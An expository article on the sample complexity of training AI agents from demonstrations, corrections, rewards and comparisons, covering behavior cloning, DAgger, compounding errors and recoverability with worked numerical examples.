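# How much oversight is needed from demonstrations, corrections and rewards

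## Four kinds of feedback and how their cost is counted

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files until a bug is gone or steering a car across town. People train agents in two broad ways. In imitation learning, an expert supplies actions for the agent to copy. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts and receives a score, or a verdict on which of two attempts was better. In both cases, a person or a stronger AI model standing in for one has to provide the feedback. The amount an agent needs depends heavily on the kind of feedback. On the simple lock described below, one kind needs a single attempt and another needs half a million. The amount matters more as agents take on longer tasks, because longer attempts take more time to demonstrate and judge.

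### The agent and its task

Theorists model an agent as a sequential decision-maker, which acts, finds itself in a new situation, and acts again. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, for example, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to fix bugs in codebases. The model opens files, runs commands and finally submits a patch.

The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses an action. For a self-driving car, it might be the positions and speeds of everything nearby. For a language-model agent, it is the whole history, because the model takes in all its commands, their outputs and its own written reasoning before each step. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as running a test. A *policy* is the rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, in each state. For example, "brake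 if the light is red" is part of a driver's policy. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, such as from bug report to submitted patch. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in a trajectory, which can reach 80 for these software agents.

Reward is a score for how well an attempt went, and the *reward range*, R, is the largest total reward one trajectory can earn. If a patch either passes its tests or fails them, R = 1. If a delivery robot earns a point for every step without a collision, R = H. *Regret* is the expected reward of the expert minus that of the learned policy. If the expert fixes 90 bugs in 100 and the learner fixes 80, the regret is 0.1. The expert need not be perfect, so zero regret only means doing as well as the expert. Some results compare the learner with the best possible policy instead. Others, such as those in *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017), an earlier study of imitation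 learning, add up the shortfall over every attempt made during training rather than measuring the shortfall of the finished policy.

The reward range, R, causes a lot of confusion. A regret of 0.1 is a tenth of what the agent can earn when R = 1, but a thousandth when R = 100. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that an agent learning from one score per attempt can need on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts to bring its regret down to ε, on tasks where each step earns up to one point. If we measure regret as a fraction of the largest possible total, this becomes H²/ε². At a horizon of 100, the two expressions differ by a factor of 10,000 for the same task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, keep R and H as separate symbols to avoid this confusion.

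The learner's *policy class*, Π, is the set of policies it can represent. A thermostat with 20 temperature settings has a class of 20 policies. The bounds depend on the logarithm of the class's size, log|Π|, so doubling the number of policies adds only a little to the feedback required. Neural networks have continuous weights and so can represent infinitely many policies. Theorists usually work with a finite class for simplicity, and Foster and colleagues extend their guarantees to infinite ones. *Realizability* is the assumption that the class contains the expert's policy. This assumption fails for the thermostat if the householder also turns the heating down when going out, since no fixed setting can copy that.

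### What the supervisor sees and returns

For a *demonstration*, the supervisor sees the task and, acting as the expert, does it alone. This produces a trajectory that records each state and the action taken there, but no score. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavior cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions. Practitioners often flatten the trajectories into separate state-action pairs, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, so one 80-step demonstration becomes 80 training examples. These examples cover only states that the expert reached, so a learner that reaches other states has no example to follow, and its errors can compound.

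For a *correction*, the supervisor sees a state that the learner itself reached and returns the action the expert would take there. Data collected on the learner's own trajectories is called *on-policy*. The best-known algorithm for this, DAgger, repeatedly runs the learner, collects corrections on the states it visits and retrains on all of them. In practice the supervisor may take over instead of labelling single steps. In one attempt that Lauffer and colleagues report, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, then the stronger model took control, found it and submitted a working patch. Such a takeover produces a sequence of expert actions that starts from a state the expert would never have reached. Methods also differ in who decides when the learner needs help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, separates algorithms that query the expert for labels, robots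 that request help, and humans who step in when they see trouble.

For *scalar rewards*, the supervisor only watches an attempt and scores it with a number. An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole trajectory, such as whether the patch passed its tests. A *step reward*, also called process supervision, is a score for each step, as when a reviewer goes through the log and marks every command as useful or useless. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares the two data formats. Both contain the same states and actions, but step-reward data includes a reward for each of the H steps, while outcome-reward data includes only their sum. Unlike a correction, a low step reward marks an action as bad without naming a better one.

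For a *comparison*, the supervisor sees two attempts, which can be short clips, and says which is better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated both ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons on segments of at most 50 steps, and its definition of a comparison allows a tie. Researchers often prefer comparisons on the assumption that people find it easier to rank two things than to grade one. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either attempt is. If two patches both break the program, one may still be judged better, and adding ten points to every attempt's score would not change the result of any comparison.

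### Five units of cost

A bound on the amount of feedback means little unless the reader knows what unit it uses. The common units are trajectories, labelled states, bits of information, human hours and attempts by the learner.

A demonstration of 100 steps counts as one trajectory or as 100 labelled states. An expert who instead corrects a single state in each of 100 attempts has also labelled 100 states, but across 100 trajectories. This difference explains why two correct theorems seem to contradict each other. Foster and colleagues count trajectories, and prove that without further assumptions about the policy class no method using corrections improves on behavior cloning from demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states, and prove that corrections can beat demonstrations when a wrong action loses little reward if the expert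 takes over afterwards. (The largest such loss is called *recoverability*, μ.) Li and Zhang also define C, the ratio of the cost of one correction to the cost of one demonstrated action, which they take to be at least 1. They expect a correction to cost more, and a large enough C removes the advantage of corrections.

Multiplying by H is also not enough to convert between the two, because the steps of one trajectory depend on each other. Foster and colleagues point out that, because of this dependence, the general guarantee on a cloned policy's average error per step does not improve as the demonstrations get longer. A hundred states from one attempt can be much less informative than one state from each of a hundred attempts.

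Bits measure how much information a label can carry. A label of success or failure carries at most one bit, while an expert's choice among 1,000 possible commands can carry about ten.

A project pays for people's hours, and some labels take longer than others. In the robot-teaching set-up of *ASkDAgger* (2025), one kind took about 40 seconds and another about 8. Watching without stepping in also takes time, so *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) counts every step that the expert has to monitor. That is the entire training run if a human decides when to step in, but only the steps on which the expert acts if the robot asks for help. Two methods with the same number of corrections can therefore take very different amounts of a person's time.

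The last unit, attempts run by the learner, is the usual one in reinforcement learning. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses it to state its bounds. Half a million attempts may need only computing time if a test suite scores them, but that many are infeasible if a person has to read each one or a robot arm has to perform it. Attempts can also substitute for labels. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) describes a family of tasks in which the learner gets one recording of the states an expert passed through, without the actions. The learner can recover the expert's policy after a number of attempts proportional to H, whereas learning the same tasks from reward alone takes exponentially many.

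### A lock with 20 switches

As an example, suppose an agent faces a lock with 20 switches. It sets them one after another, each up or down, and then tries the handle. Exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences opens the lock. The horizon is 20, and the reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise.

One demonstration reveals the sequence. So does one attempt with every step marked right or wrong, because the learner can flip the switches marked wrong and open the lock on the second try. With success-or-failure feedback, each failed attempt eliminates only one of about a million sequences. A learner that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 attempts on average, and one that guesses at random without tracking its attempts needs twice as many. Comparisons are hardly better. Two failed attempts are equally bad, so a comparison helps only if the pair happens to contain the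 right sequence. Presenting new attempts in pairs halves the number of verdicts but doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

| Feedback | What the supervisor supplies | Learner's attempts until it knows the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 demonstration (20 actions) | 0 |
| Corrections | 20 actions | 1 |
| Step rewards | 20 marks | 1 |
| Outcome rewards | about 524,000 verdicts, on average | about 524,000, on average |
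| Comparisons | about 262,000 verdicts, on average | about 524,000, on average |

The ranking reverses if feedback is measured in human hours. The handle shows whether each attempt worked, so a machine making one attempt per second would open the lock in about six days with nobody present. The other three kinds of feedback require a supervisor who already knows the code. If there is no such person, outcome rewards are the only option.

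A better algorithm does not solve this problem. Ren and Xie analyze the same lock with H switches and a fixed set of random attempts, each labelled open or shut. For 20 switches and at most 262,144 attempts, their theorem implies that any learning method has an expected regret of at least 1/8 on some code. The attempts almost never include one with all 20 switches in the correct position, but each switch is correct in about half of them, which is good *coverage* by one common standard. Coverage is how well the collected data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. By contrast, the expert in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*'s binary tree can tell the learner at any fork which branch leads to the better result, and each answer removes half of the remaining tree.

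The example is extreme because only one sequence is right and there is no partial credit. Changing either condition quickly shrinks the gap. If 1,000 of the million sequences opened the lock, outcome rewards would need about 1,050 attempts. If the lock displayed how many switches were right, the learner could flip them one at a time and open it in at most 21 attempts. A supervisor who preferred the attempt with more correct switches could reveal the code in 20 comparisons. The two-way switches also make step rewards look more effective, since marking an action "wrong" identifies the right one. With ten positions per switch, a mark of "wrong" leaves nine to choose from, and the learner may need ten attempts.

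Partial credit can also mislead an agent. The "diabolical combination lock" in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has ten actions per step and sometimes gives a small reward for leaving the correct path. Random search finds the full reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most practical tasks are far easier than either lock, because many different patches fix the same bug and a trained language model does not type commands at random. An agent that already succeeds one time in ten needs only about ten attempts, on average, to reach a success.

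### The running example

Bounds are easier to compare with one set of numbers, so we use H = 100, R = 1, log|Π| = 50 (natural logarithm), a target regret of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01.

A hundred steps is slightly longer than the longest software attempts above. R = 1 means that an attempt either succeeds or fails. A target regret of 0.1 lets the learner succeed up to ten percentage points less often than the expert. The failure probability means that unrepresentative examples may cause the learner to miss this target in at most one training run in 100.

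A log|Π| of 50 corresponds to about 5 × 10²¹ policies, which is roughly the number of possible lookup tables with 72 situations and two actions in each. This is tiny compared with the number of policies a language model can represent, so the totals computed from the bounds are illustrations and cannot guide a real training budget. But when two bounds are both proportional to log|Π|, their ratio does not depend on the value chosen for log|Π|.

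The figure of 50 also depends on the agent using the same table at every step of a long task. Foster and colleagues call this parameter sharing, and the transformer networks behind language models have it. If the agent had a separate table for each of the 100 steps, log|Π| would be 5,000, and a bound on feedback proportional to log|Π| would be a hundred times as large.

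## Demonstrations and compounding errors

A cloned policy's errors can compound once it leaves the states its demonstrations cover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. This result became a standard reason for preferring interactive methods on long tasks. But in 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that under certain conditions the number of demonstrations need not grow with the horizon.

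Both results are correct. Ross and Bagnell hold the learner's error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed.

### The quadratic argument

For example, a delivery robot might cross a warehouse in 100 steps and earn one point for each step on its route, so H = 100 and R = 100. The expert always stays on the route and earns all 100 points.

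The classical argument assumes that the learner chooses a wrong action with some small probability ε on the states that the expert visits. It also assumes that one error leads to unfamiliar states. If the robot turns into the wrong aisle, for instance, it has no example of how to get back. The most pessimistic assumption is that the robot earns nothing for the rest of the attempt after its first error.

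The loss then depends only on when the first error happens. The learner loses all 100 points if its first error is at step 1, and one point if it is at step 100. A first error at step t loses H − t + 1 points. It happens with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because the learner must get the previous t − 1 steps right. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the loss by the probability and sums over all steps. When ε is small, the first error is about equally likely at each of the H steps and loses about H/2 points on average. The expected loss is therefore about ε × H × H/2, or εH²/2.

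With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this comes to 5 points out of 100. The exact sum is 4.9. The loss rises quickly for longer tasks, even though the error rate per step stays the same:

| Horizon | Points lost if one error ends all earning | Points lost if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 of 100 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 of 200 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 of 1,000 | 1 |

Ross and Bagnell's theorem, as *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) states it, says that the loss is at most H²ε, where ε is the error rate averaged over the states that the expert visits. This bound has no factor of one half because the errors may come early. An average rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that the robot errs 10% of the time on its first step and never afterwards. It would then lose all 100 points in a tenth of its attempts, an average of 10 points instead of 5.

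The H² in the bound also depends on the robot earning points at every step. If it instead earns a single point for arriving, and any error stops it from arriving, then with ε = 0.001 and H = 100 it fails about 9.5% of the time, or roughly εH. The classical bound is RHε in general, and becomes H²ε only when R = H.

### Do language models behave this way?

Some evidence from language models supports the premise that one error leads to more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models both the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps increased. Context length explained only part of the decline, because models were also more likely to err when their context contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before answering reduced it. This suggests that a constant ε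 underestimates how often a model errs once it has made a mistake.

Even so, a model with a low enough error rate can complete a long series of steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes computing an MD5 checksum through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. If any uncorrected error ruined the result, a model would need an error rate below about 0.35% per step to succeed half the time. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable with self-consistency, sampling several answers to the same small calculation and keeping the most common one. They present the result as evidence against pessimism about long chains of steps.

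Both experiments measure the error rates of existing models, so they don't establish how many demonstrations a learner needs. The premise that an error eliminates all later reward is also too harsh for many software tasks, because an agent that breaks a program can often see the failed test and undo its change. The amount of reward lost to a recoverable error matters most for corrections, which the next section covers.

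### From error rates to numbers of demonstrations

The classical theorem gives the loss for a policy with a known error rate, but not the number of demonstrations needed to reach that error rate.

Ross and Bagnell constructed a task and a policy with error rate ε whose loss grows as H²ε. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would never produce this policy if it had seen even one demonstration, because that is enough to clone the expert perfectly on this task. The example proves that a policy with a given error rate can lose this much reward, but it doesn't show how hard it is to learn a better one.

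To fill the gap, theorists used a standard guarantee from supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples. With n demonstrations of any length, it guarantees an error rate of at most about log|Π|/n per step. Multiplying by RH gives a regret bound of about RH·log|Π|/n, which is quadratic in the horizon when every step earns reward.

Foster and colleagues improve on this calculation by treating each demonstration as a single example of how to do the whole task.

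### Learning whole trajectories

Their result concerns behavior cloning with *log loss*. At each step of a demonstration, the learner assigns a probability to the action that the expert took. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Language models are trained with the same loss to predict text.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total log loss on a demonstration shows how likely the learner would be to choose the expert's entire sequence of actions in those states. For example, on a 100-step demonstration, one policy might give the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at every step, while another gives it a probability of 1 at 99 steps and 0.01 at the remaining step. Both have an average error of about 1% per step, but the first reproduces the whole sequence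 37% of the time and the second only 1% of the time. Their log losses are 1.0 and 4.6, so training to minimize log loss would select the first policy.

The proof for a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state, goes as follows.

Suppose the learner acts and we ask at every state what the expert would have done. If the two never disagree, the learner earns what the expert would earn; otherwise it loses at most R. Regret is therefore at most R times the probability of at least one disagreement on the trajectory.

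**Swapping the learner and the expert.** The demonstrations come from the expert's trajectories, while the regret depends on the learner's, which is the difficulty behind the classical argument. However, the learner and the expert pass through the same states with the same probabilities until they first disagree. The probability of at least one mismatch is therefore the same whether the learner acts and we consult the expert, or the expert acts and we consult the learner. The *number* of mismatches can be very different, since a lost robot may disagree with the expert at every remaining step, but the proof needs only the probability of at least one.

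A policy and an environment together give every possible trajectory some probability. *Squared Hellinger distance* measures how far apart these probabilities are for the expert and the learner. It is calculated by taking the square roots of each trajectory's two probabilities, squaring the difference between them, and adding up the results for all trajectories. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that divides this sum by two. In that version, the distance is 0 if the two policies produce each trajectory equally often, and 1 if they have no trajectories in common.

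When the expert is deterministic, the probability of a mismatch is at most twice this distance. For example, if the expert always produces the same trajectory and the learner reproduces it 90% of the time, the probability of a mismatch is 0.1 and the distance is 1 − √0.9, or about 0.051.

Minimizing log loss means choosing the policy under which the observed demonstrations are most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Its standard guarantee applies to whole trajectories as well as to single labels. With n independent demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance falls to about log(|Π|/δ)/n, where δ is the failure probability. H does not appear because each demonstration counts as one draw, however many steps it has.

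Putting these steps together, Foster and colleagues bound the regret by 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

In the running example, log(2|Π|/δ) is 50 + log 200, or about 55.3, so reducing the regret to 0.1 takes 8 × 55.3/0.1, or about 4,400 demonstrations. At 100 steps each, this is about 440,000 expert actions. If the task took 200 steps and log|Π| stayed the same, the number of demonstrations would still be about 4,400, but the expert would have to perform about 880,000 actions. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task, even though H does not appear in the guarantee.

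Much of this total comes from the constant 8, which allows for learners that act at random. If every policy in the class is deterministic, a simpler argument is enough, because log loss then rules out any policy that disagrees with a demonstration even once. A policy that mismatches the expert on 10% of trajectories matches one demonstration with probability 0.9, and 520 demonstrations with probability 0.9^520. Even with 5 × 10²¹ such policies in the class, the chance that any of them matches all 520 is below 1%, so about 520 demonstrations are enough. The same kind of reasoning gives the 4,400, so the eightfold difference shows how loosely such bounds predict the number of demonstrations actually needed.

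### The premise that changes

Foster and colleagues keep the most pessimistic part of the classical argument, that a single wrong action can lose the entire reward, and do not assume that the learner can recover. However, they replace the fixed probability of error at each step with the probability of any error during a whole attempt, and show that this falls as 1/n regardless of the horizon.

Suppose the warehouse robot has learned from 1,000 demonstrations, using the deterministic class from the running example. The simpler argument guarantees that it disagrees with the expert on at most about 5.5% of trajectories. If it disagrees on 5.5%, its average error rate per step could be anywhere from 0.055%, with one wrong step in each affected trajectory, to 5.5%, with all 100 steps wrong. In either case, the robot loses at most 5.5 points out of 100 on average, because it can't lose more than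 100 points on any trajectory.

The older calculation multiplies the 5.5% error rate from the bunched case by 100 steps, which makes sense only if the errors are spread out. This gives a loss of 550 points out of 100. No policy learned from these demonstrations can be this bad, because errors that were both frequent and spread out would have shown up in the demonstrations, and the policy would have been rejected for its high log loss.

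Errors still compound, so a policy with an error rate of 0.001 per step does worse on longer tasks, as Ross and Bagnell's theorem predicts. But longer demonstrations also provide more chances to catch such errors during training, and under Foster and colleagues' assumptions the two effects cancel out.

### How the horizon comes back

The new bound does not contain H, but R and log|Π| can each depend on it. Foster and colleagues distinguish tasks with a limited total reward from tasks that give a reward at every step, and policies that share parameters across steps from policies with separate parameters for each step. In the table, L is the logarithm of the number of policies available for a single step, which is 50 in the running example. The last column uses their full bound, with a target regret of a tenth of the reward range.

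| Reward | Parameters | Regret, up to a constant | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure (R = 1) | Shared across steps | L/n | 4,400 |
| Up to one point per step (R = H) | Shared across steps | HL/n | 4,400 |
| Success or failure (R = 1) | Separate for each step | HL/n | 400,000 |
| Up to one point per step (R = H) | Separate for each step | H²L/n | 400,000 |

Rewarding the agent at every step makes the task harder to learn if the target is a fixed number of points, but not if it is a fixed fraction of the possible reward. To lose no more than 0.1 points out of 100, the learner would need about 440,000 demonstrations with shared parameters and 40 million with separate ones.

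In practice, sharing parameters across time steps lets a robot apply what it learns at one step to others. Suppose a robot should always stop when a person crosses its path. Seeing the expert stop at step 12 then also teaches it what to do at step 80. Otherwise, it must learn the same rule separately for each of a hundred steps. Sharing can still cause errors if the right action depends on the time. A robot that must return to its charger after step 90 needs the step number, or its battery level, as part of its state.

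The last row of the table still has the classical H² factor, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that it cannot be removed in general. They study tasks with a limited number of states, |S|, where the policy is a lookup table with a separate entry for every state at every step. Each step earns up to one point. When the expert is deterministic, behavior cloning has expected regret of order |S|H²/n.

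Their proof uses the fact that a cloned policy can be wrong only in a state that no demonstration visited at that step. The probability of meeting such a state, averaged over the steps, is at most (4/9)·|S|/n. Multiplying this by H², as in Ross and Bagnell's theorem, bounds the expected loss. With 72 states and 100 steps, the bound is 320,000/n points, so 32,000 demonstrations keep the expected loss to at most 10 points out of 100. This is far fewer than the 400,000 in the table, partly because it limits the average loss over training runs instead of the loss in 99% of them.

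Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task with many rare states to show that no other method can do better in general. The expert's action in any normal state earns reward and leads to a state chosen at random. Every other action leads to a dead end with no reward. At each step, the learner has a chance of order |S|/n of meeting a state it has never seen at that step. It has to guess the expert's action there, and if it guesses wrong, it loses all the remaining reward.

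Asking the expert questions during the learner's own attempts does not help on this task. If the learner ignores the expert's advice, it reaches the dead end and can learn nothing more from that attempt. If it follows the advice, it produces an ordinary demonstration. Sharing parameters helps because each of the n demonstrations then provides H examples for the same table. This reduces the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state by a factor of about H, so the quadratic loss becomes linear.

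Knowing how the environment works can also reduce compounding. Rajaraman and colleagues consider a learner that knows the probability of every result of every action, as it might with an accurate simulator. Their method, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the expert exactly on states that appear in the first half. On other states, it chooses actions so that its trajectories reach each state and action about as often as the trajectories in the second half do. This reduces the regret to order |S|H^(3/2)/n. At a horizon of 100, that is a tenfold improvement, ignoring constants, without additional labels. No method can get below order |S|H/n even with this knowledge.

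### A limit for interactive learners

For tasks that give a reward at every step, Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H/n when parameters are shared. The bound applies both to learners that only receive demonstrations and to those that can consult the expert during training.

A simple task shows where this limit comes from. Suppose an attempt starts in an unusual room with probability 1/n, and the robot stays there for all H steps. One of two buttons gives the robot a point per press, and the expert knows which. There is about a 37% chance that none of the n demonstrations starts in this room. The robot must then guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. Its expected regret is about 0.37 × 0.5 × H/n, or 0.18H/n.

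An interactive learner has the same problem. If it makes n attempts of its own, it also has a 37% chance of never starting in the unusual room, and so of never asking which button is right there. This is true even though mistakes are easy to correct, since the robot would lose only one point if the expert took over after one wrong press. The H in the lower bound comes from the reward at stake in a rare situation, not from one error causing another.

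This lower bound is on the number of trajectories, so it is compatible with Li and Zhang's result that corrections can require fewer labelled states.

### Experts who act at random

Many experts sometimes take different actions in the same state. A driver may pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, and a language model that samples its output can write different commands from the same history. For such experts, Foster and colleagues' guarantee still has no separate factor of H, but regret falls more slowly, as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

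Suppose an expert faces two doors and chooses the left one 60% of the time. Only one door leads to a reward, and the learner doesn't know which. To match the expert's reward whichever door that is, the learner has to estimate the 60% accurately. Its estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points with 100 demonstrations and by about half a point with 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the error only ten times smaller. A deterministic expert would have shown the learner which door to choose in one demonstration.

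As Sriraman and colleagues restate the theorem, regret is at most of order R times the Hellinger distance plus R times its square. The first term dominates when the distance is small. Ignoring constants, reaching a regret of 0.1 with R = 1 takes ten times as many demonstrations as it would with a deterministic expert, and reaching 0.01 takes a hundred times as many.

Rajaraman and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that the expected regret in their tabular setting falls as |S|H²·log(n)/n even when the expert acts at random. The results differ because theirs averages over training runs. In the example with the doors, some learners choose the left door too often and others too rarely, so some earn more than the expert and their gains cancel out the losses of the rest. The average regret is zero although almost every learner is slightly wrong. Someone who trains a single agent cannot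 rely on this average, so the 1/√n rate describes their situation better.

### Experiments with longer horizons

Foster and colleagues tested their predictions by training policies with log loss on tasks of different lengths. They rescaled the rewards so that the largest possible total did not depend on the horizon, H. If the classical bound described what happens in practice, regret on this scale should rise in proportion to H when the number of demonstrations is fixed.

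In Walker2d, a simulation of a two-legged robot learning to walk, regret stayed about the same as the horizon increased. In the Atari game Beamrider, it fell slightly, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more examples for a network that uses the same parameters at every step. The theory gives only an upper limit on regret, so an improvement is consistent with it.

The third task was to generate text in a Dyck language, which consists of correctly matched brackets, such as "([])()". Here regret did grow with the horizon. Foster and colleagues' explanation is that a longer string can contain more open brackets for the model to track, so the policy that solves the task may be more complex. In the bound, log|Π| then increases with H even though the model uses the same parameters throughout.

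The Dyck result is a warning for language-model agents, because fixing a bug in 80 steps may require more kinds of knowledge than fixing one in 10. A guarantee that depends on log|Π| does not imply that both tasks need the same number of demonstrations. The two control tasks are also favorable cases, because their experts were trained networks. A network can imitate another network more easily than it can imitate a person who notices things that the learner's sensors do not detect.

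### What the guarantee requires

The number of demonstrations needed stays the same as the horizon grows only if the reward range and the complexity of the policy class also stay the same. The learner must also find the policy in its class with the lowest log loss, which training a neural network does not guarantee. And the demonstrations must be independent, complete attempts at the same kind of task the agent will face later.

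Realizability is also essential. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that without it, the error of log-loss cloning can grow with H even with unlimited data. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), log loss also cannot reliably imitate a deterministic expert when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Walker2d has continuous actions, so the theorem for finite classes does not guarantee the good results there.

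The demonstrations must also be free of mistakes if the goal is to match an expert who makes none. Sriraman and colleagues study an expert who follows a good policy but has a probability η of taking an action from some other distribution at each step. Cloning still works well if the learner only has to do as well as this noisy expert. But if it has to match the good policy itself, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the horizon H once η exceeds about 1/H, roughly as (1 − η)^(−H). No other method that learns only from recorded demonstrations avoids this in general.

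The reason is clearest when a slip ends the useful part of a demonstration. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip, 37% of 100-step demonstrations have no slips. At 5%, that falls to about one in 170, and at 10% to about one in 38,000, so the learner rarely sees how to complete the last part of the task.

These slips are common, since people make typing errors and a language model serving as the expert sometimes samples a bad action. Sriraman and colleagues find that interaction solves much of the problem. If the noise pattern is known and the learner can ask the same noisy expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, a number of attempts proportional to H² is enough.

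## Corrections on the learner's own attempts

Corrections give the learner examples for the states its own mistakes lead to, which demonstrations often leave out. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used this idea in DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which they introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Whether DAgger saves the expert effort depends on how much reward the learner can lose from one wrong action, and on whether we count attempts or labels.

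### How DAgger works

1. The expert performs the task a few times, and the learner trains a first policy on these demonstrations.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it passes through.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. The learner adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The policy that does best in a final test is the result.

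Suppose a warehouse robot turns into the wrong aisle after its first round of training. The expert labels the states in that aisle with the actions that lead out of it. The next policy can leave the aisle but may get stuck at a loading bay, in which case the expert labels the states there in the next round. The data gradually include more of the places the robot's own policies take it.

Early policies can be so poor that they mostly visit states a better policy would never see. DAgger can therefore let the expert take some of the actions during training, with a share that shrinks towards zero. This made little difference when Ross and colleagues tried it in Super Mario Bros., where a full stage is about 4,250 units long. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage when the expert's share halved every round, and 2,980 when the learner took every action after the first round.

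In the same game, cloning stopped improving even with more demonstrations. The expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so it never demonstrated what to do right beside one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those states with the actions it would take. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering labels, and more laps of demonstrations again did not improve cloning. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each.

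These learners were simple linear models, and the Mario planner could read the game's internal state, so the learners probably could not represent their experts' policies. Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the expert's policy, so the poor results of cloning are compatible with it.

### Why one of the policies must be good

Each new policy visits different states, so a policy that fits all the data collected so far may still do badly on the states it reaches next. Ross and colleagues addressed this problem with results from *online learning*, which studies learners that must choose a policy each round before finding out how they will be tested.

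Each round of DAgger measures a policy's error by how often it disagrees with the expert on the states that the current policy visits. After N rounds, we can compare the learner's average error with that of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight and tested on the states from all N rounds. The difference, γ, is the learner's average regret, which here measures prediction error rather than reward. An algorithm is *no-regret* if γ shrinks to zero as N grows.

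Let ε be the error rate of the best single policy. By the no-regret property, the learner's policies, each tested on the states it visits, have an average error rate of at most ε + γ. At least one of them must do at least as well as the average, so its error rate on its own states is also at most ε + γ. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains the expert's policy, ε is zero, because that policy agrees with every label.

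Retraining on all the data means choosing the policy that would have done best across all rounds so far. This strategy is no-regret if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves like a bowl around a single lowest point. One more round of data then cannot move the lowest point very far, so consecutive policies become more and more alike. The loss of a neural network does not have this shape, so the original proof does not cover most modern learners.

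The original guarantee also requires a lot of data. One term in it accounts for the learner seeing only some of the states each policy could visit. At a horizon of 100, reducing this term to an error rate of 1% with a failure probability of 0.01 takes about 92,000 attempts. Later analyses based on log loss give guarantees with far fewer attempts.

### Mistakes that the expert can repair

A low error rate on the learner's own states is useful only if each error loses little reward. Recoverability, μ, measures how much an error can lose. The loss from a wrong action in a given state is the expected reward if the expert acts from that state onwards, minus the expected reward if the agent takes the wrong action and the expert does everything afterwards. μ is the largest such loss over all states, actions and steps.

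Suppose an expert fixes 90% of bugs within a limit of 100 steps. If a software agent edits the wrong file, the expert can take over and undo the edit, losing only a few steps. The chance of success might fall from 90% to 88%, a drop of 0.02. If the agent instead submits an unfinished patch, the attempt is over and the expert can't fix it, so the chance of success falls from 90% to zero, a drop of 0.9.

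Since μ is a maximum, one irreversible action makes it large even if every other mistake is harmless. An agent that can submit a patch at any moment has a μ close to R. A small μ is realistic only if irreversible actions are blocked or need approval.

When μ is small, corrections avoid the compounding described in the previous section. To see why, suppose the learner controls the first t steps of an attempt and the expert controls the rest. The combined policy is the expert's at t = 0 and the learner's at t = H. Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step, in a state the learner has reached, and the expert still acts afterwards. The change therefore has no effect on performance if the two agree in that state, and lowers it by at most μ if they disagree.

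Adding up these H changes gives the whole regret:

Regret = the sum, over steps t = 1 to H, of E[Qₜ(sₜ, expert's action) − Qₜ(sₜ, learner's action)]

Here sₜ is the state that the learner reaches at step t, E is the average over its attempts, and Qₜ(s, a) is the expected reward from step t onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert chooses every later action. The regret is therefore at most μ times the expected number of disagreements per attempt. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε on the states it reaches itself, this bound is μHε.

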